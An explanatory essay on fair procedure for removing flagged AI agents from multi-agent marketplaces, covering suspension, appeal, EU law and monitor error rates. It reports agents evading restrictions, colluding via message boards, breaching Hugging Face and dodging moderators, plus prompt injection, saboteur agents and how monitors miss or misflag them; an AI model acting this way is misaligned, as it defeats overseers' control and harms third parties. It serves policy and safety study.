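# Due process for AI agents removed from multi-agent systems after being flagged

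## What happens when an AI agent is flagged and removed

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and observing the result. Most current agents are built around a large language model. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages, tasks or payments. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, agents form a system once they can affect what the others do or know, even if their only link is a file that all of them read. One bad agent can harm the rest through such links, so whoever runs the system will sometimes want to remove it. Due process for AI agents concerns how to do this without also removing agents that have done nothing wrong.

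A removal involves several parties. The host runs the system and decides which agents may take part. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and is responsible for it. A monitor is a program, often a language model, that scores agents' behaviour for signs of trouble. An agent's peers, the other agents in the system, may also report it. A peer with a motive may try to frame an honest agent by making it appear to be at fault. A credential issuer vouches for an agent's identity so that parties that have not dealt with it before can recognise it.

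One organisation can hold several of these roles. A company that runs its own agents on its own insurance claims is both host and operator, and can switch an agent off without wronging anyone else. Fair procedure matters most in a marketplace, where the host and operator are separate. The operator loses money when the host removes its agent, and the host may know only what the agent did in that marketplace.

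### From flag to reinstatement

A removal starts with a flag, a report from a monitor or a peer that an agent may be misaligned, compromised or faulty. The host can respond with a suspension, a temporary and reversible loss of some or all access. For example, the agent might still be allowed to read listings but not to make payments, or it might be disconnected entirely. Someone then checks whether the evidence meets the standard of proof, which is how probable fault must be before the host may take a given measure. If it does, the host may order exclusion, which is removal with no set date of return.

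Revocation cancels the credential by which others recognise the agent, so it affects the agent even in systems that never received the evidence. The effects spread furthest in a federation, a group of independently run systems that accept one another's members or credentials. An appeal is a review by someone other than whoever ordered the removal. Reinstatement has to restore the agent's access, credentials and standing, which can return at different times. An agent that can log in again but still has a bad record may find no one willing to trade with it.

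Actual hosts combine some of these stages. Reid and colleagues describe a retail marketplace in which sellers' agents drift to high prices by matching one another's increases, without exchanging messages. The marketplace's monitor detects the pattern and automatically suspends the agents from trading, much as a stock exchange halts trading in a crash. For contested deals, they propose agreements that name arbitrators and standards of evidence, but concede that these work only at human speed. An appeal against a suspension would be just as slow, while the suspension takes effect immediately.

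A script can block an agent before anyone has made a decision about it, so it is useful to distinguish the block from the decision. Wikipedia's blocking policy makes this distinction for editors. A block disables an account's ability to edit, whereas a ban formally withdraws the privilege of editing, and administrators may use a block to enforce a ban.

### Why hosts act before they know

Hosts want to suspend flagged agents first because agents act, and share what they have learned, faster than people can investigate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have worked alone on separate tasks used an internal software store as a message board, shared ways around their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents were on the board in the week of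 the attack, and 700 of them joined in, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an outside investigation. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the tests did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that other OpenAI agents used a German programming wiki for about two months to trade tips for cheating, and that one agent posted a way to reach a backup when the wiki's moderators began to delete the pages.

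OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down an AI system, according to the Center for AI Safety.

A needless pause in a developer's own test runs wastes some research time, but in a marketplace it harms an operator who may have done nothing wrong. The July incident also gives a reason not to flag every agent found near an attack. Some agents came upon the message board, recognised in their written reasoning that the others were attacking real systems, and left. A monitor that flagged any contact with the board would have flagged them along with the attackers. OpenAI adds that communication between agents is not itself a fault,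 since the company also builds systems whose agents have to talk to one another.

### Misaligned, compromised or faulty

Suspending an agent gives the host the time it needs to find out what is wrong. A flag usually records behaviour, such as an odd payment or a message with hidden commands. The same behaviour can have different causes, and a fix for one may not work for another.

A compromised agent is one that an outsider has taken over through its input, usually by prompt injection. A web page or forum post contains instructions, and the agent follows them when it should treat them as data. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 such attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The operator of a compromised agent is a victim. The host should cut the agent off from its peers quickly, because the planted instructions may direct it to pass them on. The operator can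 then replace the agent's credentials, clear the planted text from its memory, fix the vulnerability and put it back to work. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, warns that the damage is much harder to undo once poisoned text is in memory that several agents share. It also stresses that containment is difficult until someone has worked out which agent, message and step caused the failure. A host that removes only the agent that misbehaved most visibly may leave the source in place.

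An agent may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its operator did not intend, because of its model's training or the goals set in its instructions rather than because of an intruder. Restarting it from a clean copy then reproduces the problem. By 8 July, OpenAI had rebuilt its software store and revoked the agents' credentials, but by then the agents had a new message board. The company later quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the model chiefly responsible and stepped up its work on training models to stay within their tasks. When one agent is misaligned, others that no monitor has flagged may be misaligned too. Operators often run many copies of an agent from one specification, and Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw then recurs identically in all of them. It makes sense to exclude a misaligned agent until its operator can show that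 something in it has changed.

Sometimes a flagged agent is only malfunctioning, and sometimes the defect is not even in the agent. Reid and colleagues give the example of a coffee order with the date 03-07-2026 and the quantity 18. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. The supplier's agent would look to a monitor like one that accepts orders and fails to deliver. Removing that agent would leave the ambiguous form in place for the next pair of traders. The case calls for a repair and a test, perhaps with a short suspension while the engineers work.

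The causes can also overlap. In the July incident, one agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers, reasoning that its task did not cover real systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. OpenAI classes the whole episode as misalignment, but a peer's message had steered this agent much as an attacker's would. A process that puts every case into a single category will sometimes fix only part of the problem.

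### Blanket bans

A host may not have the information it needs for a diagnosis. In October 2026 it emerged that several large US banks were blocking third-party AI agents as a class. Customers had been giving agents their usernames and passwords, which breaches the banks' terms of service (CBS News, *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, 2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions in an account, and one executive described difficulty telling the agents apart at all.

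Banks restrict outside AI agents to different degrees. Citi does not let them log in or make transactions, though customers can still grant certain data services read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it has settled who is liable for a payment that an AI authorises, and JPMorgan Chase is blocking agents until its own protective tools are ready, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Morgan Stanley blocked them although it had not seen any go rogue, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). In November, Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, reported that banks were telling customers they would bear the consequences if an agent made a mistake or was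 hacked. By then, some banks had also tightened limits on their own agents, according to sources in Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026).

A ban of this kind involves no finding about any individual agent, and it knowingly shuts out honest ones. Because the rule depends only on whether an agent comes from outside, an operator has no fact to dispute and can object only to the rule itself, which brings the host's motives into question. Albu notes that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold 1.6 trillion dollars in deposits that pay no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost 47 billion dollars a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. Agents that move idle cash to better accounts threaten that money. The banks' security worries may be genuine, but the banks are not neutral judges of whether agents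 should be let in.

Even so, a blanket ban has some merit where the host cannot tell good agents from bad. It does not require an accurate monitor or single out any agent as a wrongdoer, and read-only access preserves part of the benefit. Removing a single flagged agent is harder because the host must be able to recognise that agent and attribute the conduct to it.

### Due process in plain words

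In law, due process limits how the state may take something away from a person. For the removal of an agent, five plain elements will do:

- **Notice:** the host tells the operator that it has acted, when, and what access the agent has lost.
- **Reasons:** the host names the rule and the conduct that it believes broke the rule.
- **A chance to answer:** the operator can offer logs, or another explanation, before the loss becomes lasting.
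- **An impartial decision:** the person or program that decides has no stake in the result and did not raise the flag.
- **Review:** someone else can look at the decision again and undo it.

A small case from March 2026 had most of the elements of due process. A volunteer Wikipedia editor noticed several articles from an account named TomWikiAssist and contacted it. The account replied that it was an AI, and another editor blocked it under the rule against unregistered bots, according to ForkLog. The account was questioned before it was blocked, the reason was a published rule, and the editor who blocked it was not the one who had first questioned it. Wikipedia's policy also lets editors ask for a review of a block they think is improper. Gizmodo reported that the agent wrote on its blog that the block was in line with policy, since it had not applied for approval. The case was easy, though,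 because the account admitted the one fact that mattered, that it was an AI, and nobody had to decide whether its edits did harm or why it made them.

Afterwards, the agent filed a conduct complaint against human editors, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes several posts on the agent's blog objecting to the ban. A human operator had directed the protest, according to Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'*. A host that receives a flagged agent's defence cannot tell from the text alone whether it comes from the model, the operator or, if the agent is compromised, the attacker. That is a good reason to notify the operator through a separate channel and take the answer from there. The operator also has something to lose. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability do not deter agents as they deter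 people, because agents' identities are transient, and want an identifiable party to answer for each agent.

### A marketplace of 10,000 agents

The example used throughout is an invented marketplace, run by a single host, where 10,000 agents from many operators buy and sell services, exchange messages and make payments. Each agent carries a credential that other marketplaces accept. At first, 100 of the agents are at fault because they are misaligned, compromised or malfunctioning, and the rest are honest. The base rate, which is the share of agents at fault before any monitoring, is therefore 1%.

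Marketplaces like this one are not common yet. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few of them deliberately connect agents to one another, although retailers' automated pricing systems already react to competitors many times a day on Amazon. The example also simplifies the problem by fixing the number of agents at fault, which a real host would have to estimate.

The host in the example does not know which agents make up the 100. Its monitor reads messages and transactions and flags what looks wrong, but it misses some agents that are at fault and flags some that are honest. If the host ignores a flag, a compromised agent may infect its trading partners. If it acts on every flag, some honest operators will lose their sales while their agents are suspended, and those agents may also be removed from other marketplaces if the host has their credentials revoked.

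## Who is owed a fair process, and why

The marketplace host could protect itself from a flagged agent by cutting it off. Whether it should do more depends on who is harmed if the agent turns out to be honest. A host may owe a fair process to nobody, to the system as a whole, to the operator, or to the agent itself. Who is owed the process affects how it should be designed. For example, secret audits of past removals might protect the system well but give the operator no say.

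### Nobody

On the simplest view, an agent is a tool, and its operator doesn't owe it a hearing before shutting it off. Salib and Goldstein (2026) observe in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems today are the property of the companies that create them. They also explain that an owner would not hesitate to replace a system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40% with one whose goals overlap by 80%, because the replacement is worth much more. An operator can often start a fresh copy of an agent within minutes. Holding a hearing first also leaves a dangerous agent connected. In the Hugging Face attack, a host that waited for each of the hundreds of agents to answer would have acted too late.

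This view suits a company that runs only its own agents. In a marketplace, the operator pays for the replacement, so the host has less reason to be careful about which agents it replaces. Replacement also fails when the monitor is at fault, because a new copy of an honest agent will behave as the old one did and be flagged again.

### The system

A host that cares only about its marketplace still has a reason to check its removals, because mistaken removals are harder to notice than missed threats. Victims complain when the monitor misses a compromised agent, but an honest agent that has been flagged and disconnected can no longer show by its conduct that it was honest. If nobody can object, the host will count the removal as a success and may later train the monitor on it.

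Research on automated government decisions supports this argument. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) defines contestability as the ability to challenge a decision effectively, and values it partly as a way to discover systemic errors. Errors can come from biased training data, a program that misstates the rule it applies, incomplete facts about a person, or an official who misreads an unclear recommendation. A tool that works with probabilities will also make some mistakes even when it works as intended. In the marketplace, an operator who explains that a new payment format triggered a flag may have found a fault that affects hundreds of agents. Landau and colleagues want agencies to track the number and nature of challenges, treat a high rate as a possible sign of a flawed system, and remain open to abandoning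 the automation.

They also want decisions to be reproducible, so that the same inputs give the same output when someone challenges a decision. This is difficult if the monitor is a language model, since its answers can vary between runs and its provider may retire the version that flagged the agent. The host should at least record the model version, its instructions, the behaviour it scored and the score.

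Appeals are an imperfect way to find errors, however. Operators of cheap agents may not bother to appeal, and operators of rightly removed agents may contest every removal automatically. Landau and colleagues call for research on the similar risk that bots will flood public agencies with comments. A host that wanted only to measure its monitor's mistakes would do better to investigate a random sample of all removals, appealed or not. Concern for the system is therefore a stronger argument for audits than for giving any particular operator a hearing.

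### The operator

The operator has a claim to a fair process even if hearing from it does nothing to improve the marketplace. It loses sales while its agent is offline, may break contracts the agent was carrying out, and may lose the reputation it built through past trades. It may be blameless even when the flag is correct, for example if its agent was compromised. It also has evidence the host lacks, such as the agent's instructions and its logs from other marketplaces.

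The host can reply that the operator accepted terms allowing removal at any time and could have raised its prices to cover the risk. This reply is reasonable when operators can easily go elsewhere, but weaker when one marketplace is the main route to customers, or when the host competes with the agents it removes, as a bank does with agents that move idle deposits to better accounts. Operators also cannot price the risk properly if the host keeps its monitor's error rate secret.

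Landau and colleagues recommend that government agencies send a notice explaining how they reached a decision and what a person must present to contest it. People should also be able to raise relevant facts that the automated process ignores. If the law covers medically necessary treatment, for instance, they should be able to prove necessity with evidence that the computer program doesn't consider. Similarly, if a marketplace prohibits fraud, an operator should be able to show that a payment was honest, even if the monitor scores only how unusual it was. A private host, however, has a duty to hear people only if a statute or contract creates one, while constitutional law often imposes that duty on public agencies.

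### The agent itself

Some scholars think agents could have claims of their own. One argument, based on welfare, is that cutting off or deleting an agent may wrong it if it can suffer. There is no agreed test for whether an AI system can suffer.

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems rights would make humans safer. Their argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that are at least as capable as people and can pursue long-term plans, whether or not they are conscious. They argue that current law would put people and AGI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by trying to disable the other, although both would be better off at peace. A company gains by shutting down a misaligned system, and the system gains by resisting. Threats of further punishment would do little to deter the system, because it already expects to be shut down.

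Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, the closest equivalent to due process, would prevent conflict. People could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI became more capable, and even a credible promise might not be enough, because the right would help one side roughly as much as it hurt the other. Trade benefits both sides, so Salib and Goldstein would let AGIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Through many small deals, both sides would come to gain more from peace than from winning a conflict. If a marketplace removed an agent with these rights, the agent could sue for its unpaid balance and get a hearing like anyone else with a contract. The argument applies only to agents that can plan strategically, and Salib and Goldstein accept that conflict could still arise.

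*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can split up and assign where useful, without first deciding whether an AI is conscious. It compares agents with ships. A court can arrest a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and sell it to pay a judgment if nobody appears to defend it. A court might likewise seize the funds of an agent that has outlived its owner and pays its own server bills. This kind of personhood mainly makes an agent easier to punish, but the procedure also gives an absent owner a chance to come forward. A marketplace host that cannot trace an agent's operator could copy the procedure by freezing the agent's balance and publishing a notice before disposing of the money.

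Whether a removed agent is itself owed a fair process is disputed. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 against legal personhood for AI, partly because people could use it to escape liability. A dishonest operator, for example, might blame a fraud on an agent with no assets. Leibo and colleagues warn that developers have commercial reasons to make agents seem vulnerable, and think policy should aim to reduce conflict between people instead of protecting the supposed feelings of machines. Someone concerned with welfare would answer that an agent that can suffer has a claim whether or not recognising it is useful to anyone. A host cannot settle this dispute, so the agent's interests are a weak basis for a whole process, but they may still justify simple precautions, such as storing a removed agent instead of deleting it.

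### How much process: Mathews v. Eldridge

Even if a host owes the operator something, it has to decide how much. US courts use a test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports. It had given him its reasons and let him reply in writing, but he wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed three factors:

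- **The interest at stake:** what the person stands to lose, and for how long.
- **The risk of error:** how likely the existing procedure is to reach a wrong result, and how much added safeguards would help.
- **The cost to the decider:** the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguards would require.

Eldridge lost because disability benefits, unlike welfare payments, did not depend on financial need, and written medical reports usually settled whether someone was disabled. He could also have a full hearing later and receive back pay if he won, though a final decision typically took more than a year.

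The test applies to public authorities, but a private host can borrow the reasoning. In a simplified form that the Court itself did not use, an added safeguard is worthwhile if

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of a wrongful removal, L is the operator's loss from one, and C is the cost of the safeguard. C includes any harm that the agent does if it stays connected during the review.

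Suppose an honest agent in the marketplace earns its operator $10 an hour, half of the agents the host wants to suspend are honest, and a review takes one hour of a person's time and costs $50. A mistaken one-hour suspension costs the operator about $10. Even a perfect review before suspension would save only 0.5 × $10 = $5 per case on average, and a compromised agent could infect its trading partners during the review. The host should therefore suspend first, but it should still send the operator an automatic notice with reasons, which costs almost nothing.

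The result is very different for a permanent exclusion, which costs the operator about $175,000 if the agent would have traded for two more years. If a review that includes an answer from the operator lowers the chance of a mistake from 20% to 10%, it saves $17,500 on average, enough to pay for 350 hours of a reviewer's time. The host can keep the agent suspended during the review, so nobody else is at risk. A three-day wait costs an honest operator $720, far less than a mistaken exclusion would.

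This result depends on what the exclusion covers. If the operator can register a replacement the next day with no loss of standing, a mistake costs only $240. The same review then saves $24, less than the $50 it costs, and the people who call agents replaceable are right for practical purposes. They are wrong if the exclusion also applies to the operator's next agent or bars the operator from other marketplaces.

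The comparison with Eldridge's case is also imperfect because back pay would have made up much of Eldridge's loss, while an operator recovers lost sales only if the host agrees to pay for them. A later hearing is therefore less useful to the operator unless it comes with compensation. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the Court's test focuses mainly on the accuracy of a procedure and neglects the dignity of the person heard. This objection matters little for a company that has lost a trading agent, but it could matter more if agents have interests of their own.

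### What EU law gives operators

Some operators already have legal rights against a host. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting service that suspends a user's account over illegal content or content that breaks its terms must give reasons, including the facts, the rule and any use of automated tools. Online platforms, which are hosting services that make users' information available to the public, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which cannot be fully automated. Users can also take disputes to a certified outside body, but its decisions are not binding. Small companies are generally exempt from the rules on complaints and outside disputes.

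The Platform-to-Business Regulation (P2B) of 2019 covers businesses that sell to consumers through a platform. The platform can suspend a business immediately if it gives its reasons by the time the suspension takes effect, but it must normally give 30 days' notice before ending the service, with exceptions such as repeated breaches of the terms. This resembles the marketplace calculation, where suspension can come first but exclusion should wait.

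Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands defend these rules in their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, arguing that advance notice lets a business challenge a termination before it takes effect. They add that P2B's complaint system covers technological problems and other measures that affect a business, while the DSA's covers only illegal content and alleged breaches of the platform's terms. The broader system would help an operator whose agent had merely malfunctioned.

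P2B was still in force in October 2026, but it may not survive in its current form. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing most of it, arguing that the DSA had made much of it redundant (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The rules on suspensions and complaints would remain until the end of 2032. National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have considered a milder version. In April, the Council's presidency suggested keeping the articles on terms, ranking, unequal treatment and enforcement indefinitely (Council of the EU, 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*). That list does not include the article on suspensions. In June, the presidency kept this compromise and added a review every three years (Council of the EU, 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital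 rulebook*), but changing the law also requires the European Parliament's agreement.

An operator who is an individual may have a further right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It restricts decisions about a person that software alone makes and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies cannot use this protection.

None of these laws gives rights to an agent, because they protect people and legal entities such as companies. They also do not cover many multi-agent systems. A company that runs only its own agents has no outside user to notify. A closed network of suppliers' agents does not make information available to the public, so the DSA's complaint rules do not apply, and P2B does not apply if no consumers buy there. In the example marketplace, P2B does not protect an operator whose agent only buys services. It is unclear whether the DSA covers a suspension over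 odd payments, since its rules concern information that a user provides. Where these laws do not apply, an operator has to rely mainly on its contract with the host.

### What each answer requires of a host

A host that owes nobody a fair process needs little more than a reliable way to disconnect agents. If it wants to protect the system, it also has to save the evidence behind each flag, investigate a sample of removals and fix the monitor when it finds a pattern of errors.

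Operators are owed all five elements of due process. They should receive notice and reasons when their agent is suspended, a chance to answer and an impartial decision before any exclusion, and a review afterwards.

If the agent has interests too, the host should preserve its memory and settings. The host may also need to appoint someone to speak for the agent, because the operator's interests can differ from the agent's. For example, the operator may find it cheaper to abandon the agent than to defend it.

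All four answers let the host immediately suspend an agent that appears dangerous, and all give the host a reason to keep good records. Even an owner who regards agents as tools wants to know whether a replacement will fail in the same way. The answers differ mainly on exclusion, where only the claims of the operator and the agent give anyone a right to be heard. In an open marketplace, the operator's claim is the best basis for that right because the operator's losses are measurable, EU law already recognises some of them, and the host does not have to decide whether agents have minds.

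How much review the host should provide still depends on how often its monitor is wrong. The calculation for the one-hour suspension assumed that half of the flagged agents were honest. With only 100 of 10,000 agents at fault, the true share of honest agents among those flagged could easily be higher.

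## How often monitors flag honest agents

Suppose the marketplace's monitor catches 90% of the agents at fault and flags 2% of the honest ones. It then flags 90 of the 100 agents at fault and 198 of the 9,900 honest agents. Only 90 of the 288 flagged agents, or 31%, are at fault. This percentage is the monitor's precision. If the host excluded every flagged agent, more than two thirds of the operators it cut off would have honest agents.

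The monitor has still classified 98% of all agents correctly. But a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99%, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when few agents are at fault. The chance that a flagged agent is honest is 69%, but readers can easily mistake the false positive rate of 2% for that chance. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy because it ignores how rare faults were.

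### How precision depends on the base rate

Let r be the share of agents at fault that the monitor flags, f the false positive rate and b the base rate. Then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The calculation is easier with odds. Before any flag, the odds that an agent is at fault are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, r/f, which is 0.90/0.02 = 45. The odds become 45 to 99, a probability of 31%. If the ratio is 1, the monitor flags honest and bad agents at the same rate, and the host learns nothing from a flag.

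The same monitor gives very different results at different base rates:

| Agents at fault, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 500 | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |

A vendor that tested this monitor on equal numbers of good and bad agents could truthfully advertise a precision of 98%, but the monitor's precision in the marketplace would be 31%. Catching all 100 bad agents would raise that only to 34%. Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it from 31% to 90%.

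Hosts rarely know their base rate, and it may be well below 1%. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is at most one moderate alert per 10,000 runs. An alert does not prove a fault, and the monitor may have missed some faults. But if only one agent in 10,000 were at fault, the example monitor would flag about 200 honest agents to catch it.

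The base rate can also jump. During the Hugging Face attack, about 58% of the agents on the message board joined in. A flag from the example monitor on an agent from that board would have been right 98% of the time. A host that has just confirmed that one agent is compromised should therefore take a flag on another agent more seriously if the two have traded with each other.

### Repeated checks

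A host normally checks each agent many times. If every check wrongly flags 2% of honest agents, and the errors are independent, an honest agent has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of getting through 50 checks without a flag. About 64% of honest agents, or 6,300 in the marketplace, would be flagged at least once. Even if the host waited for a second flag before acting, it would act against 26% of honest agents. For only 2% of honest agents to be flagged over 50 checks, each check could wrongly flag an honest agent only about once in 2,500 times.

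In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. A monitor that misreads an agent's payment format will probably misread it every time. In the extreme case, the monitor would flag the same 198 honest agents at all 50 checks and never flag the rest. Fewer operators would have an honest agent flagged, but 50 flags against one agent would be no stronger evidence than a single flag.

A low error rate per action can still mean that many honest agents are flagged, because each agent takes many actions. The AI company Anthropic uses a classifier to approve or block actions by its coding agent, Claude Code, in place of the user. The classifier is meant to catch overeager actions, such as deleting shared code after misreading an instruction. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that it wrongly flags 0.4% of actions in real traffic and misses 17% of real overeager ones.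 At that false-flag rate, if errors were independent, an honest agent would have a 50% chance of at least one false flag after 173 actions.

### Error rates in tests

The same classifier did much worse in a stress test summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The testers gave Claude Code jobs such as cleaning up old code branches and restarting services, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The classifier flagged 22 of 111 safe actions (20%) and 27 of 142 dangerous ones (19%), so in this test a flag did not help distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. A host should not assume that an error rate measured on routine work will hold for unusual work.

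For *StepShield* (2026), Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues generated 108 "rogue" runs, in which a coding agent went beyond its task, for example by sending private data to an outside server, and 108 clean runs of the same tasks. A language model that read each step before the agent carried it out caught 95% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. A list of 847 suspicious text patterns caught 86% of the rogue runs but flagged 78% of the clean ones. In the rogue runs it caught, the list flagged the agent an average of five steps before the agent did anything wrong, which means that many of its correct flags were luck.

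Felicia and colleagues also calculated precision for a more realistic mix in which 8.1% of runs are rogue, and got 60% for the language model and 9% for the pattern list. At the marketplace's base rate of 1%, the figures would be 15% and 1%. The 15% is uncertain because it is based on only six false flags in 108 clean runs. The true false positive rate could plausibly be between 2.6% and 11.6%, which would put the precision between 8% and 27%.

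*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared several monitors designed for groups of agents, testing them on teams in which attackers controlled up to 40% of the agents. G-Safeguard, which analyses the pattern of messages between agents, wrongly flagged 20–26% of honest agents when the team worked in fixed rounds and 45–50% when agents worked at their own pace, as they would in a marketplace. The paper's own monitor, AcMAS, reads activations, the numbers inside a model as it works. It flagged 4–7% of honest agents and caught 92–95% of compromised ones. However, a marketplace host usually cannot read the activations of models that operators run on their own servers or rent from a provider.

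### A filter that removed honest specialists

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies teams in which each specialist agent holds part of the evidence for a question and a coordinator gives the final answer. Each specialist sends the coordinator a short written statement and its internal memory, which is the numbers its language model computed while processing the evidence. This is called latent communication because much of the information is in a form people cannot read.

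Brito and Baquero ran 65 questions with 253 specialists in total, and told one specialist per question to support a wrong answer. A verifier scored the written statements and removed specialists that scored badly. The results were:

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious specialists | 33 | 32 |
| Honest specialists | 89 | 99 |

Of the 122 specialists the verifier removed, only 33 (27%) were malicious. The other 89 were honest, which means it removed 47% of the 188 honest specialists. Since 26% of all the specialists were malicious, removing 122 at random would have worked almost as well. The filter also slightly reduced the number of questions the team got exactly right, from 15 of 65 to 13.

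The same paper describes a test that rejected no honest specialists. It compares the magnitude of the numbers in each specialist's memory with the median for its peers, and rejects a specialist whose ratio is above 1.25. Brito and Baquero tried it on attackers that replaced part of their memory with random numbers or multiplied it by eight. The test caught the attacker in all 65 questions under both attacks, and the results were the same on 7,405 questions from another dataset.

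The magnitude test achieved its perfect record under narrow conditions. Each team had exactly one attacker, the test could reject at most one specialist, and Brito and Baquero chose the threshold after the fact. With two attackers, allowing one rejection left many attacks in place, and allowing two discarded about half of the evidence. When attackers kept their numbers at a normal magnitude, the test caught none of them. One such attack, which required access to the coordinator's model, cut the share of exactly right answers from 32% to 8%. Brito and Baquero did not try the test on specialists that merely argued for a wrong answer, the behavior the verifier had to detect, so the test's record does not show that it would have done better at the verifier's job.

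### Questioning a suspect

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, looked for saboteurs that hide their intentions. They planted one in each team and told it to promote an inferior answer, change the question, present false information as settled, or drag out the discussion. Their detector, AgentXposed, combines a personality assessment with an interrogation:

1. A language model rates each agent on the six traits of HEXACO, a psychological model of personality in which one trait is honesty and humility.
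2. It updates the ratings as the agent talks. If they have moved by more than one point on average, AgentXposed treats the agent as suspicious.
3. It then asks questions based on the Reid technique, a method of police interrogation, and adapts them to the agent's earlier answers. The final decision depends on how far the ratings have moved.

Of the agents AgentXposed flagged, 75–84% were saboteurs (its precision), and it caught 56–78% of all saboteurs. It was worst at catching those that dragged out the discussion, because they looked much like careful honest agents. Xie and colleagues do not give a false positive rate, so a host cannot directly calculate the precision at another base rate. Their role descriptions suggest teams of about three. If one in three agents in the tests was a saboteur, a detector with the same error rates would have a precision of only 6–9% in the marketplace.

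### Comparing the monitors

The table below applies the published error rates to an assumed base rate of 1%. The tests differ in difficulty and in what they count, so the table is not a ranking of the monitors.

| Monitor | Source | Counted per | Bad cases flagged | Honest cases flagged | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code classifier, real traffic | Resilient Cyber | action | 83% | 0.4% | 68% |
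| Claude Code classifier, stress test | besthub.dev | action | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| Language model reading each step | Felicia and colleagues | run | 95% | 5.6% | 15% |
| List of text patterns | Felicia and colleagues | run | 86% | 78% | 1% |
| AcMAS | Xu and colleagues | agent | 92–95% | 4–7% | 12–19% |
| G-Safeguard, agents at their own pace | Xu and colleagues | agent | 49–55% | 45–50% | 1% |
| Verifier reading statements | Brito and Baquero | agent | 51% | 47% | 1% |

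At 1% precision, the host would do about as well by picking agents at random. The best figure, 68%, is measured per action, so false flags would add up as an agent keeps working.

Most of these tests contained far more bad cases than a real marketplace is likely to have. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring, tries to correct for this by calculating precision at a base rate of 8%. That figure comes from the share of people's chatbot queries that are malicious, which the paper describes as only a proxy for misbehaviour by models. Even at 8%, none of the models tested had both good enough precision and few enough misses. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) scores monitors by their miss rate and false alarm rate. These are more useful to a host than precision alone, because the host can combine them with its own base rate.

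### Honest agents that look guilty

Some false flags would remain even if the monitor observed everything an agent did. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows why in a study of a different problem, finding AI agents that employees run on company laptops without approval. Such an agent typically keeps a connection open to a language model and runs commands on the computer. Canale and Soulis built "behavioural twins" of three agents. Each twin ran the same script with the same timing as its agent, but connected to an ordinary service, such as a catalogue of software packages.

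If a dishonest agent and an honest one behave identically, a detector that uses only behavioural data must classify them the same way, so it will either miss the dishonest agent or wrongly flag the honest one. Collecting more of the same data cannot solve this, so the detector needs another kind of information.

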